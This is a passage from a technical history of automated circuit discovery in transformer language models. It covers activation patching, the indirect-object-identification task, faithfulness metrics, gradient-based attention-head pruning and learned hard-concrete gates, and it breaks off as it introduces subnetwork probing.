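# A history of automated circuit discovery, from attention-head pruning to edge attribution

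## Circuits, patching and the terms of the search

Automated circuit discovery is a group of methods for finding the parts of a trained neural network that carry out a particular task. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside such networks. Each method takes a network and a behaviour, such as finishing a certain type of sentence with the right name, and returns a circuit. A circuit is a small subgraph of the network's components and connections that still produces the behaviour when the rest of the network no longer carries information about the task. Researchers found the first circuits in language models through manual experiments. The automated methods replace most of that search with an algorithm, and the oldest of them began as techniques for making networks smaller.

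Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Much of it concerns one model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019.

### A transformer as a graph

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the text. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Every head and every MLP reads the stream and adds its output back in. A final matrix then turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.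 The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

Because components only add to the stream, the input to any component is the sum of the token's encoding and the outputs of all earlier components. Elhage and colleagues point out that this links any two layers directly, however many layers lie between them. The model can therefore be drawn as a directed graph. The nodes are the components (heads and MLPs), the input encoding and the final logits, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output. Each edge is one term in a sum rather than a separate wire in the model, so an experimenter can change what one component receives from another and leave every other connection alone.

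GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) give it 32,491 edges. Counting each head's query, key and value as separate inputs gives exactly this total, with 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) report 32,923 edges for the same model. The difference is 432, or three for each of the 144 heads, presumably because their graph also links each query, key and value to its own head.

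Other constructions differ by much more. The head-level graph in *Circuit Condensation* (2026) has 2,041 edges for GPT-2 small. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a separate copy of each component at every token position, which gives averages of 585,000 to 593,000 edges on the task described next. A claim that a circuit keeps one per cent of the edges therefore means little without knowing which graph was used.

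### Indirect object identification

The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model scored the right name above the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts.

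The task suits the purpose because the answer is a single token and a simple procedure solves it: collect the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. It is still in use four years later, for instance in *Circuit Condensation* and in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies the prompts that GPT-2 small answers incorrectly.

### Ablation and patching

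A circuit experiment needs pairs of matched prompts, a clean input that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted input that does not. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues corrupt the sentence by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", so that no name occurs twice and the model assigns "Mary" and "John" about equal probability. Wang and colleagues use three unrelated names throughout.

The choice of corruption limits what an experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer changes but the sentence still has a repeated name, so a component that only detects that a name is repeated may look irrelevant. They advise using narrow changes to explore what a component tracks, and broad ones, such as replacing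 every name, to confirm that a circuit is complete.

To ablate a component is to replace its activation, the vector it outputs, with something uninformative. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Zero has no special meaning inside the model, though, and later components may depend on an activation's usual average as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
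- Mean ablation substitutes the average activation over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the set has to fit the task. Wang and colleagues averaged over their three-name prompts, because every IOI prompt contains a duplicated name and an average over IOI prompts would have preserved that fact.
- Resample ablation substitutes the activation that the component has on another input, usually the matched corrupted prompt.

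Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling, citing an argument that replacing activations with zeros or means puts the model into states that no real input would produce. Hanna and colleagues also resample, but consider mean ablation a reasonable alternative in practice.

Activation patching uses this substitution as an experiment. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt with one chosen activation overwritten by its stored value. The model recomputes everything downstream, and the change in the output measures the effect of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction noising, since it corrupts part of a clean run, and it shows which activations are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to show which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two can give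 quite different results, as the example at the end of this section shows.

Patching a component's output changes the input of every later component at once. To test a single connection, one patches only what component v receives from component u. The same device serves to run a whole circuit. Give each edge e a number iₑ, equal to 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the input to v is then

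Σ over all edges e = (u, v) of [ iₑ · zᵤ + (1 − iₑ) · z′ᵤ ]

where zᵤ is the output of u in the current run and z′ᵤ its stored output on the corrupted prompt. With every iₑ at 1 this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt, and with every iₑ at 0 it is equivalent to the model on the corrupted one. A circuit lies in between, usually much closer to the second, because the great majority of edges carry corrupted values.

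### Measuring the change in output

For IOI the usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found a mean of 3.56 for GPT-2 small. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The measure is easy to read, but it needs a designated wrong answer and ignores every other word in the vocabulary. It also has no upper limit, so a circuit can score higher than the full model if it leaves out components that reduce the difference, and GPT-2 small has some of these.

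KL divergence avoids both problems. It is the sum over all tokens of P · log(P/Q), where P is the full model's distribution over next tokens and Q is the circuit's. It equals zero when the two distributions agree and is positive otherwise. Researchers can compute it for any next-token task without specifying a right or wrong answer. It also penalises a circuit for being better at the task than the model. Conmy and colleagues judged it the least flawed of the metrics they tried, but noted that no metric was best on every task.

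### The workflow by hand

By 2023 several research groups had found circuits in much the same way. Conmy and colleagues set out their common procedure in three steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a dataset of prompts that elicits it, and a metric for how strongly the model shows it.
2. Choose the units of analysis (heads and MLPs, single neurons, or units split by token position), which fixes the graph.
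3. Patch, again and again, and remove components and connections that turn out not to matter, until a subgraph is left.

Researchers then repeated the steps with a slightly different dataset or finer units until the explanation satisfied them.

In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues carried out the third step by working backwards from the logits, using a form of patching that isolates the direct path from one component to another. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Patching three heads in the late layers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero), greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching two others, 10.7 and 11.10, raised it. They found that the first three attend to "Mary" and copy that name into the output, and called them name movers. The other two lower the logit of the name they attend to.

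Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" in particular. By patching the paths into the name movers' queries, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They then patched the paths into those four and found earlier heads that detect the repetition. At each stage they also inspected attention patterns and designed separate tests of what the new heads did. The finished circuit has 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes. The researchers did not intervene on the MLPs, although the model fails at the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

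The count of 26 heads is specific to GPT-2 small and isn't the number the task inherently requires. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari trained small models from scratch on a symbolic version of IOI, and a model with a single layer and two heads reached perfect accuracy. GPT-2 small learned to predict text in general, and it handles this kind of sentence in a much more roundabout way.

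The third step is the best suited to automation because it consists of many near-identical experiments. Testing each of the 32,491 edges separately would take 32,491 patched runs for every batch of prompts. ACDC, the algorithm Conmy and colleagues proposed, automates this step, while people still choose the task and interpret the results.

### Faithfulness

A candidate circuit must pass a test before researchers study it in place of the model. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes the aim as finding a minimal subgraph that keeps the model's performance within a set margin when everything else is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically test only whether the subgraph is sufficient, and don't claim to have found the smallest one.

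Faithfulness is the name for how well it suffices. Hanna and colleagues compute it as

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score on the task metric, b the full model's score on clean inputs, and b′ the full model's score on corrupted inputs. A value of 1 means that the circuit scores as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the model on corrupted prompts. Values outside this range are possible.

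On their IOI prompts, b is 3.80 and b′ is 0.03, so a circuit that reaches a logit difference of 3.00 has a faithfulness of (3.00 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03) = 2.97 / 3.77, or about 0.79. Subtracting b′ hardly matters here because b′ is almost zero. It matters a great deal on another of their tasks, which measures whether the model follows gender stereotypes in choosing a pronoun. The corrupted prompts in that task push the model towards the opposite pronoun, and b is 0.88 while b′ is −3.22. A circuit that scores 0 on that task would get 0 if its score were simply divided by b, but its faithfulness is also about 0.79, because it has covered 3.22 of the 4.10 points between the two baselines.

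Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the gap between the two scores. Their circuit came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, which they report as 87% of its performance. When Conmy and colleagues rebuilt the circuit and ran it on prompts from a single template, it scored 3.24, or 79% of the full model's 4.11. The two studies differ in their prompts and the details of their ablations, and these percentages depend on the set-up as much as on the circuit.

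### Two redundant components

A circuit can be highly faithful and still omit components the model uses. Wang and colleagues found this when they ablated all the name movers together and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which the paper calls backup name movers, had been mostly inactive but began to copy the name after the ablation.

A small example, invented for this reference, reduces the difficulty to two components, a and b. Each passes on an input that is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is

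y = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

For values of 0 and 1, this is a logical OR. On the clean prompt, a = b = 1 and y = 1. Patching a alone to its corrupted value gives y = 1 − (1)(0) = 1, and patching b alone also leaves y unchanged. Patching both gives y = 1 − (1)(1) = 0. A researcher who patches components one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they account for the whole output.

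Denoising, by contrast, identifies both components. The corrupted prompt gives y = 0, and restoring either a or b alone raises y to 1. This advantage is specific to OR. If the output were the product ab, a logical AND, noising would identify both components and denoising neither.

Faithfulness cannot determine which circuit is correct. With baselines b = 1 and b′ = 0 in the formula, the circuits containing only component a, only component b, and both components all score 1. For such cases, Wang and colleagues proposed a further criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to behave alike after the same components are removed from each. The circuit containing only a is incomplete because removing a changes its output to 0, while the model without a still outputs 1. Applying the criterion to a real circuit requires searching an exponential number of subsets, so Wang and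 colleagues could only sample them.

Redundancy in real models is rarely as exact as in the example. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving about 30% for patching to detect. The methods below give different results on the extreme case in the example because they differ in whether they remove parts one at a time, together or gradually.

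| Year | Method | How it selects a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning) | Ranks attention heads by a gradient score and keeps the highest |
| 2021 | Subnetwork probing | Learns gates on parts of the network, with a penalty for keeping them open |
| 2023 | ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) | Patches edges one at a time and removes those with little effect |
| 2023 | Attribution patching and EAP (edge attribution patching) | Estimates the effect of every patch from gradients, first for components and then for edges |
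| 2024 | EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) | Averages the gradient along a path between corrupted and clean input |
| 2024 | Edge Pruning | Learns a gate for every edge by gradient descent |
| From 2024 | Feature circuits and replacement models | Trace features, which are finer units than heads and MLPs |

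## Ranking attention heads by gradient for pruning

By 2019, transformers typically had a dozen or more attention heads in every layer, but nobody knew how many of them a trained model needed. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from two trained models and measured how much performance fell.

The first model translates English into French. Its encoder reads the English sentence and its decoder writes the French one, with six layers each. Attention operates within the encoder, within the decoder, and from the decoder to the encoder. Each of these three kinds of attention has 16 heads per layer, for a total of 288. The second model is BERT, a Google language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The researchers fine-tuned it on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to predict whether one sentence follows from the other.

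### Removing heads one at a time, then all but one

Michel and colleagues gave each head h a mask variable ξₕ that multiplies its output, so that an attention layer computes

Σ over heads h of [ ξₕ · Attₕ(x) ]

where Attₕ(x) is the output of head h on input x. With every ξₕ at 1 this is the ordinary model. Setting one ξₕ to 0 is zero ablation of that head.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" first tested the effect of masking heads one at a time. Of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder, only 8 made a statistically significant difference when removed, and removing half of those improved the translations. The full model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures the overlap between a machine translation and a human one from 0 to 100, and no single removal from the encoder changed that score by more than 0.53 points. The effects were also fairly consistent across types of text.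 For both the translation model and BERT, the effect of removing a head on the original test set correlated at above 0.5 with its effect on text from other domains.

Next they kept only the best head in one layer at a time and left all other layers intact. In BERT, this did not significantly reduce accuracy for any layer. Most layers of the translation model also worked well with one head, but reducing the last encoder-decoder layer to a single head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU. These figures somewhat understate the losses because the researchers picked the best head using the same test set they used to report the score. When they picked it on one set and tested on another, the drop for that layer rose to 18.89 BLEU, and only half of the translation model's layers could be reduced to one head without a significant change.

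Neither experiment shows what happens when heads are removed from many layers at once. BERT's 144 heads have more than 10⁴³ possible subsets, which is too many to test. Michel and colleagues instead ranked all the heads by estimated importance and removed them starting with the least important.

### The score and its derivation

Their estimate, which later work calls the Head Importance Score for Pruning, or HISP, is the average sensitivity of the loss to the mask:

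Iₕ = average over inputs x of | ∂L(x)/∂ξₕ |

Here L(x) is the model's loss on x, the quantity that training minimises. To see why a derivative can stand in for a removal, treat the loss on one input as a function of ξₕ alone. Removing the head changes the loss by L(0) − L(1). A first-order Taylor expansion extends the slope at ξₕ = 1 in a straight line down to ξₕ = 0:

L(0) ≈ L(1) + (0 − 1) · ∂L/∂ξₕ

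so the change is approximately −∂L/∂ξₕ, with the derivative taken in the intact model. The mask affects the loss only through the product ξₕ · Attₕ(x), and the chain rule therefore gives

∂L/∂ξₕ = Attₕ(x) · ∂L/∂Attₕ(x)

which is the dot product of the head's output with the gradient of the loss at that output. Averaging its absolute value over inputs gives Iₕ.

Backpropagation computes the gradient at every head at once, so scoring all the heads takes one forward and one backward pass per example. In a blog post also called *Are sixteen heads really better than one?*, Michel (2020) compares this with measuring each removal directly, which would take one forward pass per head plus one for the intact model, or 145 passes per example for BERT and 289 for the translation model.

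The absolute value is essential because it keeps effects of opposite sign from canceling across examples. Suppose a head outputs (2, −1) on one example, where the gradient is (0.1, 0.3). The dot product is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so removing the head would raise the loss by about 0.1. On a second example, the head outputs (1, 1) and the gradient is (0.2, −0.1). The dot product is +0.1, so removing the head would lower the loss by about 0.1. The plain average over both examples is zero, while the average of the absolute values is 0.1. However, taking absolute values discards the sign, so a head that consistently harms the task scores as high as one that consistently helps by the same amount.

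### Earlier pruning work

The idea was about thirty years old. At the end of the 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* attached a coefficient to each unit of a small network and defined the unit's relevance as the error without it minus the error with it. They estimated this by −∂E/∂α, where E is the error and α the coefficient, evaluated at α = 1. This is the formula used to rank attention heads, without the absolute value. They hoped to understand networks as well as shrink them, and suggested putting coefficients on individual connections, as circuit researchers later did.

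Mozer and Smolensky had already found a weakness in gradient scores. If the network trains on squared error, the gradient shrinks as the output approaches its target, so a unit that works well looks irrelevant. One of their networks had a unit for a general rule covering fifteen cases and another for a single exception. The squared-error score ranked the exception slightly higher, at 0.033 against 0.029. When they computed relevance from a linear error instead, the rule scored 1.49 and the exception 0.17.

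Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, applied a Taylor expansion to single weights and kept a different part of it. To second order, changing each weight uᵢ by δuᵢ changes the error by

Σᵢ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ

where the g are first derivatives and the h second derivatives. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and dropped the first sum. They dropped the last sum as well, since a network with 2,600 weights has about 6.5 million second derivatives. Deleting a weight means δuᵢ = −uᵢ, which leaves a saliency of hᵢᵢuᵢ²/2. On a network that read handwritten digits, the summed saliencies predicted the rise in error well until they had deleted about 30% of the weights. After that the error rose faster than predicted, in part because the interactions between weights, which the last sum represents, had become important.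 Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept all the second derivatives and reported that *Optimal Brain Damage* often removes the wrong weights.

The head score comes most directly from Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues' *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016). They returned to the first-order term and applied it to feature maps, the output channels of image networks. They argued that the gradient averages about zero in a trained network but still varies from example to example. The average absolute value of the first-order term reflects that variation and indicates how strongly the loss depends on the feature map. Michel and colleagues describe their score as equivalent to this one.

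Molchanov and colleagues also checked the estimate by removing each of the 4,224 feature maps of an image network trained to recognise bird species, recording the change in loss, and comparing the resulting ranking with the estimated one. The rank correlation averaged 0.73 within layers but was only 0.14 across the whole network, because raw scores ran too high in the early layers. Dividing every score by the ℓ₂ norm of its layer's scores (the square root of the sum of their squares) raised the network-wide correlation to 0.73. On a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the normalised score had a correlation of only 0.55, compared with 0.72 for the *Optimal Brain Damage* criterion.

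Michel and colleagues adopted the same normalisation. As a side effect, a head's final score is relative to its own layer, so a layer that the model could do without entirely would still have some highly ranked heads.

### How much could go

Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10%. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without a noticeable loss in performance, but performance dropped sharply when they removed more. BERT tolerated more pruning on other tasks, up to 60% for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The translation model was most sensitive to losing encoder-decoder heads. Translation collapsed when more than 60% of them were removed, whereas BLEU scores were still around 30 after removing 80% of the heads from either kind of self-attention.

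The gradient estimate also gave a better pruning order than the measured effects of removing heads one at a time, even though it only approximates those effects. Molchanov and colleagues found a similarly unexpected result that may explain this. Even with exact measurements, pruning by the absolute change in loss worked better than pruning by the signed change, which first removes the parts that seem to do harm. They attributed this to instability that builds up when each removal changes the network a lot.

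Deleting half of BERT's heads, rather than masking them, sped up inference by 17.5% at batch sizes of 16 and 64, but by less than 3% at batch sizes of 1 and 4. BERT could lose only 40% of its heads on this task without noticeable damage, so these speed-ups were measured on a model pruned beyond that limit.

Evidence from a smaller German-to-English model suggests that the split between important and unimportant heads develops during training. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), performance fell in proportion to the share of heads removed. From the tenth epoch onwards, the model kept 85 to 90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

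The score is still widely used for pruning, and the sharp drop remains its main problem. In *Entropy Meets Importance*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) examined the heads pruned from BERT during the drop and found that some attended strongly to the words that decide a sentence's sentiment. The score depends on a head's output and the gradient there, so a narrowly focused head and a diffuse one can receive similar scores. Their bound on the increase in loss includes the summed scores and a second term that grows with the squared size of the removed outputs, which they consider usually small. To address the problem, they combine the score with a measure of how concentrated each head's attention is.

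*Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) instead attributes the problem to outdated scores. Removing a head changes the gradients of the remaining heads, so scores from the intact model need to be recomputed after each removal. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) masks each head and measures the increase in loss rather than using gradients. The gradient approximation was meant to avoid this computationally intensive procedure.

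### From pruning to circuits

Michel and colleagues wanted to know how much of a model is redundant and how much time pruning saves, not what each head does. Their score averages over an entire dataset, so a head that matters for one uncommon kind of sentence can rank near the bottom. The score also compares each head with zero instead of with its output on a corrupted input, so it shares the drawbacks of zero ablation. The researchers also left every MLP in place.

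Parts of the method are easy to change. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) computes the score separately for each task and prunes the most important heads, to see whether different tasks depend on different heads. Conmy and colleagues later adapted the method as a baseline for circuit discovery. They replaced the loss with a task metric and the zeros with corrupted activations, which turns the method into attribution patching with an absolute value. The lack of information about connections is harder to fix. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) points out that removing a head deletes all of its edges, but that the method cannot delete a single edge of a head that stays.

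Redundancy causes a different kind of error. In the two-component example, the output is y = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), and a = b = 1 on the clean prompt. With y in place of the loss, the derivative with respect to a is 1 − b = 0, so a scores |1 · 0| = 0. By symmetry, b also scores 0. Ranking by this score puts both components at the bottom, but pruning both changes the output from 1 to 0.

The Taylor approximation is accurate for each component alone. Removing only a leaves y at 1, as the score predicts. The error comes from treating the effect of two removals as the sum of their separate effects. Multiplied out, y = a + b − ab, and the whole drop from removing both comes from the mixed second derivative with respect to a and b, which is −1. Le Cun and colleagues discarded interaction terms of this kind. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) draws a related distinction between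 a head's importance when all others stay fixed, as in the experiments of Michel and colleagues, and its importance when the others can adapt to its removal.

Recomputing the scores after each removal would prevent the collapse. Once a is 0, the derivative with respect to b is 1 − 0 = 1, so b scores 1 and is kept. The algorithm then returns a faithful but incomplete circuit that contains only b, or only a if it breaks the tie the other way.

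## Learned gates, from head pruning to subnetwork probing

Ranking heads by gradient sets most of the pruning order before any heads are removed. Also in 2019, another group pruned translation models by putting an adjustable gate on each head and training all the gates together, so that each gate could adjust as the others closed. This method requires training to favour a small number of open gates, but the number of open gates has no useful gradient. Researchers working on image classifiers had already found a solution.

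### Penalising the number of open gates

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, multiplied parts of a network by gates and trained it to minimise

loss + λ · (number of gates that are not zero)

This count is called the L0 norm, and λ is the penalty for each open gate. The count stays the same as a gate moves from 0.3 to 0.2 and drops by one when the gate reaches 0, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. There are also too many combinations of gates to try them all, as there were with BERT's 144 heads.

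An older penalty, L1, adds up the sizes of the gates instead of counting the open ones. Gradient descent can minimize this sum, but the penalty also shrinks the gates the network needs. The L0 penalty is the same for a gate at 0.2 as for one at 1, so it doesn't shrink gates that stay open.

Louizos and colleagues made the gates random, so that gate j is open with probability πⱼ and shut otherwise. The expected number of open gates is the sum of the πⱼ, which is easy to differentiate. The loss is harder to differentiate, because each draw is either 0 or 1 and a slight change in πⱼ leaves almost every draw unchanged. Of the existing remedies, one gave very noisy gradients and another gave biased ones. A third replaced the 0-or-1 draw with a draw from the concrete distribution, which varies smoothly between 0 and 1 but never reaches exactly 0, so nothing is ever fully removed.

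### The hard concrete distribution

Louizos and colleagues kept the smooth variable and stretched it until its ends passed 0 and 1. To sample a gate z, draw a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

s = sigmoid( (log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β )

s̄ = s · (ζ − γ) + γ

z = min(1, max(0, s̄))

The sigmoid function maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The learned parameter is log α, the gate's location, and raising it makes larger values of z more likely. The temperature β controls how strongly the samples of s concentrate near 0 and 1. The second line stretches s from the interval (0, 1) to the wider interval (γ, ζ), and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The resulting z follows the hard concrete distribution. All the randomness comes from u, so z is a deterministic function of log α once u is known, and backpropagation can pass through it.

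Louizos and colleagues set β = 2/3, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1 in all their experiments. With a location of 0, a draw of u = 0.5 gives s = 0.5 and z = 0.5. A draw of u = 0.1 gives s ≈ 0.036, which stretches to −0.057 and clamps to 0. By symmetry, u = 0.9 gives a z of exactly 1.

The penalty needs only the probability that a gate is open, meaning above zero. With these settings, s̄ is positive when s exceeds 0.1/1.2, or 1/12. Undoing the sigmoid turns this condition into

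log u − log(1 − u) > −log α + β · log(1/11)

For a uniform u, the left side exceeds any number t with probability sigmoid(−t). In general terms, this gives

P(z > 0) = sigmoid( log α − β · log(−γ/ζ) )

which is sigmoid(log α + 1.60) for the values above. A gate at location 0 is open with probability 0.83, and a gate at location −3 with probability 0.20. The same calculation at the upper end gives the probability that a gate is exactly 1:

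| Location log α | Exactly 0 | Strictly between 0 and 1 | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

The training objective is now the average loss over random draws plus λ times the sum of these opening probabilities, and both parts have gradients. A clamped draw contributes no gradient from the loss, because a small change in location leaves it at 0 or 1. But other draws fall between 0 and 1, so even a gate that is usually shut gets a gradient from the loss on average.

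After training, Louizos and colleagues dropped the noise and set each gate to sigmoid(log α) · (ζ − γ) + γ, clamped as before. A location below about −2.4 then gives exactly 0, but a location of 0 gives 0.5, which leaves the part neither fully kept nor removed. Few gates may end up there in practice. Wang, Wohlwend and Lei (2019) tracked the locations during training in *Structured Pruning of Large Language Models* and found that they split into a clearly negative group and a clearly positive one.

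Louizos and colleagues trained gates and weights together from the start, with one gate per neuron or per image feature map. In one network for reading handwritten digits, training cut the inputs from 784 to 219 and the first hidden layer from 300 neurons to 214, but left all 100 neurons in the second hidden layer. The pruned network had an error rate of 1.4%.

### Two gates in competition

The example of two redundant components shows what changes when gates train together. Give component a a gate that is open with probability p, and component b one that is open with probability q. To keep the arithmetic short, let each gate be either 0 or 1. Take 1 − y as the loss and 0.1 as the price of an open gate. The expected cost is

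(1 − p)(1 − q) + 0.1 · (p + q)

The loss is 0.2 with both gates open, 0.1 with one open, and 1 with neither, so the best solution keeps exactly one component. The gradient score from the intact model was zero for both, so pruning by that score could have removed both.

Gradient descent finds it even when both gates start almost fully open. The slope of the cost with respect to p is 0.1 − (1 − q), which is positive as long as q is above 0.9, so p falls, and q falls for the same reason. Near 0.9, the gates begin to move in opposite directions. If p is 0.92 and q is 0.88, the slope is −0.02 for p and +0.02 for q, so descent raises p and keeps lowering q until a is always present and b is always absent.

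When two components are perfect duplicates, a penalty on open gates always favors removing one, because keeping both increases the penalty without making the circuit more faithful. Which one survives depends on the starting values and on chance. Either way, the resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, as it is when a gradient ranking is recomputed after each removal.

### Pruning the heads of a translation model

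Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, put one hard concrete gate on each attention head. Their models translate from English and have six layers of eight heads in the encoder. Before pruning anything, they looked for heads with recognisable roles and found three kinds:

- Positional heads attend most strongly to the word immediately before or after, at least 90% of the time.
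- Syntactic heads link words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. In an English-Russian model, the best head for going from a verb to its direct object was right 78% of the time. Always guessing the most common distance between the two words was right 41% of the time.
- One head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence.

The researchers then added gates to the 48 encoder heads of the fully trained English-Russian models and continued training with the penalty. A larger λ left fewer heads. On WMT, a standard translation dataset, they removed 38 of the 48 heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. On OpenSubtitles, where sentences average 8 tokens instead of 24, they removed all but 4 heads and lost 0.25 BLEU. Nearly every gate ended up almost certainly open or almost certainly shut, although the penalty only pushes gates toward shut. Voita and colleagues attribute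 this to the noise, which discourages middle values. They could therefore round each gate to 0 or 1 and run the result as an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

The heads that survived pruning longest were mostly those with identified roles. On OpenSubtitles, a model pruned to 17 encoder heads still had heads of every kind the researchers had described. This was an early link between pruning and interpretation, since the pruning procedure used no information about grammar.

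The researchers also put gates on all 144 heads, including those in the decoder. Pruning to 58 heads lowered the WMT score from 29.6 to 29.36, and pruning to 26 lowered it to 28.90. A model trained from scratch with the same arrangement of 26 heads scored 28.41. The heads that attend from the decoder to the encoder were the hardest to prune, as Michel and colleagues also found.

Voita and colleagues removed a far larger share of heads than the roughly 20% that Michel and colleagues could remove from their translation model, but this isn't a fair test of gates against gradient scores. The models and data differ. Michel and colleagues also left the remaining weights unchanged, whereas Voita and colleagues retrained the encoder while pruning its heads, so the surviving heads could learn to compensate.

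Voita and colleagues kept the decoder's weights fixed so that the work of the pruned heads could not move there, but they saw some functions "drift" to other heads within the encoder. Positional heads, for example, began to track syntactic relations. A head that performs a function after pruning may therefore not have performed it in the original model. This hardly matters when the goal is a smaller model, but it is a serious problem for finding a circuit, because the remaining heads are part of a network that has adapted to the pruning and may work differently from the one the researchers set out to explain.

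### Choosing the size in advance

With a fixed λ, a researcher finds out how many gates stay open only when training ends. Wang, Wohlwend and Lei reported that the same λ could lead to very different model sizes after slight changes to the learning rate or pruning schedule. They replaced the fixed price with a target. If S is the expected size of the pruned model and T the desired size, the new penalty is

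λ₁ · (S − T) + λ₂ · (S − T)²

Training adjusts the gates to lower the total objective and adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, so the penalty keeps growing until S equals T. This technique is called an augmented Lagrangian. The method also moves the target gradually, so that the model does not lose many parts at once. At the end, it keeps the gates with the highest expected values, up to the target size. Controlling size this way is also useful for circuits, since two circuits are easier to compare when they have the same number of edges.

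Other researchers varied where they put the gates and what they trained them on. In *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models*, Xia, Zhong and Chen (2022) pruned BERT with gates on whole layers, single heads and single dimensions at the same time. Each weight is multiplied by every gate that covers it, so closing any one of them removes the weight. Gates on heads alone could remove a layer by closing all 12 of its heads, but Xia and colleagues observed that this rarely happened.

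Xia and colleagues included the KL divergence between the outputs of the pruned and unpruned models in their training objective. At 95% sparsity, removing this term and a related one for the intermediate layers lowered scores by 1.9 to 6.8 points, depending on the task. KL divergence to the full model also suits circuit discovery. However, they trained the weights along with the gates, so their pruned models have the same drawback as evidence about the original model.

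*Movement Pruning* (2020), by Sanh, Wolf and Rush, removes weights according to how they change during fine-tuning, without using random gates. Pruning by size keeps the weights that are far from zero. Fine-tuning changes most weights very little, so the original model's weights largely determine which ones are kept. Movement pruning keeps the weights that are moving away from zero, so it can remove a large weight or keep a small one. The three researchers noted that the updates resemble those of L0 regularisation. Two of them soon used learned masks for subnetwork probing.

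*Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several pruning methods up to 2024 that still use the hard concrete gate.

### Subnetwork probing

The new question was what information a pretrained model already encodes. Researchers usually test this by probing. They freeze the model, train a small classifier on its internal activations, and take the classifier's accuracy as a sign that the model encodes some property, such as parts of speech. A simple classifier may miss information that is present in a complicated form, but a more powerful one may learn the task itself and succeed regardless of what the model encodes.

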